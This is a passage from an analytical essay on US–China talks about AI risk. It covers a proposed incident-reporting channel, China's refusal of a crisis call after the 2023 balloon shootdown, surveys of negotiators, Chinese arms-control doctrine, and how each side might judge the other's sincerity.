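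Honest over-reporting could do the same damage. Companies penalized for failing to report will report everything, and a Chinese office that receives forty trivial messages a week from Washington will stop reading them carefully.

Probing is harder to spot, because it can consist of true statements and reasonable questions. Beijing might report that an agent had reached some American power companies and ask which of them had noticed. The answer would show which networks had good defences. Or Beijing might release an agent deliberately, report it as an accident a few hours later and see whether Washington already knew. Washington could do either to China. The receiver can reduce this danger by acknowledging the message, passing it to whoever needs it and saying nothing about what it finds. But if both sides do that every time, neither learns whether its warnings help.

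The channel could give a rival far less information than an inspection of a data centre would. Each government decides what to put in its messages and can stop sending them at any time, which also makes the channel unreliable.

### The call that China did not take

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina, after it had drifted across the United States for several days. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. According to the Pentagon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the shootdown, and China declined. China's defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had acted irresponsibly by using force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

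The equipment worked, but the two governments had different ideas of what a call was for. The Pentagon thought the defence chiefs most needed to talk during a crisis. Beijing saw taking the call as a favour to a government that had just shot down a Chinese aircraft, and perhaps as a sign that China accepted the American version of events. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China by making those risks look manageable.

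Another, simpler reason may be that Wei had little to tell Austin. That June, Biden said Xi had not known where the balloon was, so the leadership may still have been finding out what its own people had done. The same could easily happen with AI, where the people who know about an accident work for a company and may be afraid to tell anyone.

The refusal did limited harm in 2023 because the balloon was already in the sea and the two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks later. An AI agent spreading through hospital networks would keep doing damage while officials waited for better conditions to talk.

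The comparison still makes the new channel look a little worse than it is. Austin wanted to explain something his own side had just done, and China lost little by not listening. A government would harm itself by refusing to hear about an agent inside its own hospitals, so it has a much stronger reason to answer. The channel will probably work better for warnings than for complaints. If Washington uses it to demand an explanation for a break-in, Beijing may well not reply, just as it didn't in 2023.

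The channel's design could help, because a written message that arrives automatically at an office staffed day and night doesn't require a minister to decide whether to pick up the phone. Washington and Moscow send test messages over their hotline every hour, so each knows that somebody is at the other end. Xiao has proposed that Chinese and American experts rehearse AI emergencies, together or in parallel, which would show whether the right people can be reached at night. Keeping the channel separate from the trade talks would also be safer, because an office that answers to trade negotiators might stop responding when those negotiators are in a dispute.

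### Who has gained, and what comes next in Miami

Some analysts think China has already got what it wanted from the year's summits. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that China had gained strategic space, including an easing of the technology embargo, and the United States had gained nothing strategically.

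They were judging the whole relationship, and their charge fits the AI talks less well. The latest chip restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the talks had not won China any relief from them. The talks did not slow American laboratories either. Beijing may have gained some prestige. Washington has received no publicly known warning, but it also cannot point to anything it has given up. If an accident happens before the channel works, the delay will hurt both countries.

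Chinese observers are also suspicious. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. That fits what Bessent said after Shenzhen, that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An incident channel is compatible with that position because it leaves the technological gap between the two countries unchanged.

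Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). He had earlier promised only that China would take part in some form, as RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* reported. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two men to meet.

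Neither government appears to have announced an AI session for Miami. The leaders could use the meeting there to publish a jointly signed sentence on military decisions, which would settle whether Bessent described their conversation correctly. For the incident channel, they would only need to name the two offices that will answer and specify which incidents to report.

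## How negotiators judge an adversary

American officials who have negotiated with China tend to expect less from AI talks than experts who meet Chinese colleagues unofficially. Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled seven former officials who had taken part in government dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

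Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave it better than even odds on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached some agreement in Lima, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the top four topics were nuclear risk, the danger that models help people make weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. Of these, the former officials had given only nuclear risk better than even odds.

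With so few respondents, the exact ranking means little. If one of the seven former officials had answered 5 instead of 2, the group's average for that topic would have risen by 0.43 points, enough to move a doubtful topic past the middle of the scale. If answers within each group typically differed by about a point, a gap of less than roughly 1.2 points between the groups on any one topic could easily be due to chance. The second group's optimism across nearly all the topics looks more reliable, but the same six people rated all twelve, and one or two enthusiasts could have raised every average. Kimmel found the former officials through professional connections and the others through connections and referrals, so neither group is a random sample.

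The gap is still plausible, because the two groups have had different experiences. Officials have seen Beijing break off contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Track II participants rarely see a promise fail, because nobody has to carry out what they agree to. Officials may overgeneralize from the failures they have seen, while Track II participants may not have seen enough failures to learn from. The survey is most useful as a record of what experienced people worry about.

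### What they try to find out

A negotiator needs to know whether the other side's negotiators can deliver what they promise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the internet regulator, the economic planners, the police or the army. The commerce ministry has real power over trade, but higher bodies can overrule it. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits above the internet regulator. He could deliver far more than a diplomat, but he would need engineers with him to know what to promise.

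Chinese negotiators have the same problem with Washington. The American government's main centre for testing AI models has no power over their release, and the White House pushed out the centre's new head in April 2026 after four days. Bessent has the president's backing, but his staff is small and the Treasury doesn't normally deal with AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

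Limited authority is not a sign of bad faith, however. In the US–Soviet arms talks, the top leaders usually settled the framework, and the delegations could decide only the details. This arrangement is even more likely in China, where arms control experts have little influence and the leadership's blessing gets talks moving (Zhao, 2020). In October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise said that a "green light from the top" mattered even if the first talks achieved little, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

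Negotiators also listen for departures from the other side's script. Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, told American public radio that the Chinese had been courteous but had followed "their standard diplomatic playbook" (WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026)). By contrast, R. David Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that AI was moving faster than its own government could keep up with, which he called "a really important statement" on the Brookings podcast. Governments seldom like to admit that they can't keep up, so the admission is better evidence of worry than another speech about responsible AI. The lack of such an admission is weaker evidence that a government isn't worried, because an official who improvises on national security may be risking his career.

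Two governments can use the same friendly phrase and mean different things by it. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American would probably take this to mean that people can stop a model from doing harm, but Kimmel points out that in Chinese usage such words can also mean protecting home-grown technology from foreigners. At the May summit in Beijing, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the two leaders adopted "constructive strategic stability" as a description of their relationship, but Chinese scholars disagree about what strategic stability is. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one school that thinks nuclear questions cannot be separated from wider ones, and another that uses the term in its original sense, a situation in which nobody has much incentive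 to launch a nuclear attack or start an arms race. The obvious remedy is to ask what the other side would have to do to violate the phrase, because if nobody can name such an act, the phrase isn't yet a promise.

It is harder to tell who gains from delay. American hawks think China does, and the trend in models gives them a reason to worry. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9 per cent behind in May and 3 per cent behind by October. China would benefit if talks held up new chip controls, but neither country would if they held up better tests for biological weapons risks. A negotiator therefore has to ask what the talks are delaying. The American chip rule went ahead in November despite them. Center suspects that Beijing sees an opportunity to let Americans agonise over the dangers while Chinese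 companies sell their models around the world. China could do that without any talks, so his suspicion better explains why Beijing might be indifferent to them than how it might exploit them.

Finally, negotiators ask what the other side would do if there were no agreement. Wu's *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* describes how neither superpower intended to give up missiles with several separately aimed warheads in the early 1970s, so the first agreements did not restrict them. If Chinese laboratories would test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons anyway, a promise to do so is easy to believe but hardly a concession. The parallel declarations that MacCarthy and Schonander favour would be promises of this kind, so they would disappoint an American who hopes to slow China down.

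### Test, press and verify

Center advised the Americans who would run the new talks to keep their expectations low, to have a formula ready to "test, press and verify China" on anything it agreed to, and to remember that the United States must lead in all facets of AI. His formula is a version of Reagan's "trust, but verify" that replaces trust with testing.

The incident channel shows how the sequence might work. As a test, Washington could ask Beijing to exchange short reports on an AI accident that newspapers have already covered. Chan has suggested starting with such public information, which he calls "selective sharing". If Beijing sent no report or a useless one, Washington would press by raising the failure with more senior officials and withholding the next step. To verify, it would compare Chinese reports with what American companies had found in their own networks. A country that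 passed could move on to unpublished incidents.

A government planning to cheat on something important will readily pass small tests. These tests are better at showing whether an office answers its messages than whether its leaders would keep a promise that required sacrifice. Pressing Beijing in public can also backfire, because it may refuse just to avoid appearing to give in. Center's third piece of advice makes the other two harder to follow, because a Chinese official who heard that the United States must lead in everything would wonder whether China could pass any test.

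Center allows that the result could be different this time. He said that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that having several capable models has given China confidence, and that its leaders speak more openly about safety. He thinks a general treaty to slow AI is unlikely, but that the two countries might cooperate on a few narrow dangers.

### Interest without trust

Edelman and Ryan Hass, who both take part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, think that mutual interest can keep such talks going without trust. Both countries fear that terrorists will get hold of dangerous models, and both fear stumbling into a war, so they have a reason to keep meeting as long as those fears last. Hass adds that progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that suddenly achieved a good deal. Judging the dialogue by one bad session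 would often have been a mistake, which is a reason for some caution about Geneva too.

The Korea Times sets a similarly modest goal. It says each side should see enough of the other's fears, and of its response to them, that neither can keep using suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

But governments with a shared interest are more likely to break off talks than professors are. China and the United States both suffer from a warming climate, yet China suspended their climate talks, along with military contacts, after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. The unofficial AI dialogue continued. Breaking off official talks shows anger, and it works partly because the talks are valuable. A negotiator who relies on mutual interest should therefore also consider whether the other government might someday gain more by cancelling the talks than by continuing them.

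### Does China see arms control as a struggle?

The most serious argument for expecting bad faith is about Chinese doctrine. McGuire says that Chinese strategists see arms control as a "struggle", that China has a poor record of keeping such commitments, and that its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis that would have frightened them into acting responsibly. The general view is common in Washington, and *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) notes that American experts often say China sees no value in limits on its own forces.

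The word "struggle" comes from the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) studied a decade of Chinese writing on arms control and found that the distrust was real and growing. Many strategists thought American proposals were a trap to lock in nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and claim the moral high ground. They also feared that greater openness would make China's small arsenal easier to destroy. Yet the same strategists recognised that US–Russian arms control could benefit China by making nuclear war less likely and holding down military spending.

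Mark Beall, an American, recently met Communist Party advisers and AI laboratory directors in China. In Townhall, he recounts telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

These views show that China will be hard to persuade, but they don't show that it will cheat. They are also a fair description of how great powers have behaved. Wu, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, gives an example from the first strategic arms talks. Henry Kissinger favoured a plan that capped offensive missiles and allowed each country one missile defence site. To satisfy American supporters of disarmament, he advised Nixon to offer more ambitious plans first, and he added a demand for on-site inspection to them because he knew that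 Moscow would refuse. Moscow did refuse, and the two sides settled on the plan he had wanted. A Chinese official who knows this story may suspect a similar tactic when Americans say that they would gladly limit AI if they could verify compliance.

Wu argues that regular talks and openness about new weapons helped the superpowers avoid miscalculation, and that Beijing should learn from their experience because it will probably have to join some form of arms control before long. McGuire would expect a Chinese expert to reach a quite different conclusion. One scholar's view isn't government policy, but Wu's article shows that a Chinese expert can publish an argument for arms control.

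China's record on arms control is mixed. In the early 1990s it promised to respect international limits on missile exports and then, according to the United States, sent missile equipment to Pakistan. It signed the ban on nuclear tests in 1996 and has announced none since, although American officials accuse it of conducting small ones in secret. But it has also received hundreds of visits from international chemical weapons inspectors, and in 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to limit troops near their borders and allow inspections. Those two arrangements applied the same rules to everyone, whereas a limit on AI that preserved the American lead would keep China in second place. China's participation in them is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept such a limit.

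McGuire's point about the Cuban crisis is weaker. In 1969, after the Soviet Union and China fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and Chinese leaders evacuated Beijing. The scare led to talks about the border rather than limits on weapons, so fear alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce such limits.

China's latest policy paper on arms control, from November 2025, supports both sides of the argument. It includes a section on AI and says that military AI must always remain under human control. Chinese commentators presented the country's voluntary notices of missile launches as a way to build trust. But Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, expects Beijing to keep sharing selected information while hiding its capabilities and rejecting any cap on its nuclear forces. If that pattern carries over to AI, Americans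 can hope for warnings and perhaps test results, but not a limit on computing power. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

### How Chinese experts test American sincerity

Chinese experts ask whether a proposed limit would require the United States to give anything up. A Chinese account with links to state media wanted American companies to be bound first. Xi made the general point in July, when he opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". The nuclear strategists whom Hiim and Trøan studied apply the same test to weapons. They want any deal to cover American missile defences, long-range conventional weapons and superiority in space, because a deal on warheads alone would leave out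 what they most fear. Hiim and Trøan call the Chinese attitude overly cynical but "not completely unwarranted", since by 2021 American officials had made few specific proposals that could benefit China.

Negotiators also look at whether the United States keeps agreements that have become inconvenient. When it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Chinese scholar Ling Shengli called the decision "entirely logical" for a country that stays in treaties only while they serve its interests. Chinese officials saw the American accusation that Russia had cheated as a pretext for leaving.

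A rival can also judge American intentions by what Americans say to each other. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's envoy for arms control, boasted that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended the AI talks to sceptical Americans by arguing that they would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit it", as Chow reported. A Chinese reader would see in her words the same intent to exploit the talks that Americans suspect of China.

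Each side also judges the other by how it handles access to models, and each finds reasons for distrust. Chinese researchers say they can't assess the safety of a system they aren't allowed to examine, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use Mythos. To Washington, such requests look like attempts to obtain sensitive technology. Asia Society observes that the more closely American laboratories work with their government on safety testing, the more they look to Beijing like part of the American security apparatus. An American would cite the same testing as proof of taking safety seriously.

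### When every move confirms the suspicion

The political scientist Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, judged the Soviet Union. Dulles was convinced that it was hostile, and when it behaved better he attributed this to weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles remarked that he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. He could have been right about the bombs, but an increase in Soviet forces would hardly have reassured him either.

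AI gives a convinced sceptic in either capital plenty of material. The readings in this table are my own illustrations.

| Move | How a convinced sceptic reads it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China sends diplomats | It is avoiding the subject | It wants to settle the agenda first |
| China sends engineers | They have come to learn secrets | It takes the subject seriously |
| China stops asking for chips | It is lulling Washington | It has separated safety from trade |
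| The United States proposes limits | It wants to keep its lead | It fears an accident |
| The United States rejects limits | It wants to dominate | It doubts that anyone could check them |

An adversary's action can be evidence of bad faith, but then the opposite action can't be evidence of bad faith too. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is negotiating in good faith. He expects a sincere government to send engineers rather than diplomats 80 per cent of the time, and an insincere one to do so 50 per cent of the time. If engineers arrive, he should raise his estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.40), or about 29 per cent. If diplomats arrive, he should lower it to about 9 per cent. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely he thought each was, must equal his original 20 per cent. So if diplomats make him more suspicious, engineers must make him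 less so, and an official who becomes more suspicious in both cases is no longer learning from what he sees.

One protection is to write down before a meeting what each outcome would mean. American officials could record which delegation they would expect a sincere China to send and which an insincere one, then check their notes afterwards. This would make Center's tests much more useful. Otherwise, when China passes a test, officials can decide in hindsight that it was too easy to count.

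A fixed belief can also produce the behaviour it predicts. If Washington is so sure of Chinese bad faith that it sends a delegation with nothing to offer, Beijing has no reason to send anyone important. The Americans will then report that the low-level Chinese delegation confirmed their suspicion.

### What could change a cautious official's mind

Wu's history includes the best-known case of a rival who changed the other side's mind. In Reagan's first term, the United States offered not to deploy medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union destroyed all of its own worldwide, and Moscow refused. Gorbachev gradually gave way. He dropped the demand to count British and French missiles, offered at Reykjavik in 1986 to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, and in April 1987 agreed to destroy them everywhere. He also accepted equal limits on long-range weapons, although the Soviet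 Union had more warheads to give up. A Soviet leader who was only playing for time would have been unlikely to concede so much.

The size of the effect depends on how rarely an insincere government would do the same thing. If China does something that half of sincere governments would do but only one insincere government in twenty, the official who starts at 20 per cent should raise his estimate that China is sincere to 71 per cent. If China doesn't do it, his estimate should fall only to about 12 per cent, because many sincere governments would hold back too. An official who starts at 1 per cent would reach only 9 per cent after the same act, and may well decide that it was a trick. One strong signal can therefore persuade a cautious official, but someone nearly certain that China is insincere would need several.

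Small gestures can also add up if they are independent of each other. Three of them, each as informative as the arrival of engineers, would raise the first official's estimate from 20 per cent to about 51 per cent. But a single order from Beijing to look cooperative before a summit could produce all three, and they would then count for little more than one.

To convince an American official, a Chinese signal would probably have to embarrass or hurt a Chinese company. Beijing could report a serious accident at one of its own laboratories before Washington knew about it. It could punish a company for using false accounts to distil American models. It could also require its leading developers to publish safety results. That would be a change, since only five of the ten developers that Concordia AI examined had published any with a release in the past year. Published results are the easiest of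 these signals to check from abroad, although a developer can publish a test that it knows its model will pass.

An American signal to China would have to hurt American interests in some way too. Giving Chinese institutions defensive access to the strongest models would certainly do that, but the consultant Paul Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive", and the same access might help China carry out attacks. A safer option falls under the former officials' second feasible topic: the United States could use its best models to find flaws in open-source software that both countries rely on, and publish the repairs. American intelligence agencies would lose some ways into Chinese networks. That loss would make the gesture meaningful to Beijing, but it might also lead the agencies to oppose it. Chinese officials would still have to guess how many flaws the Americans had kept for themselves.
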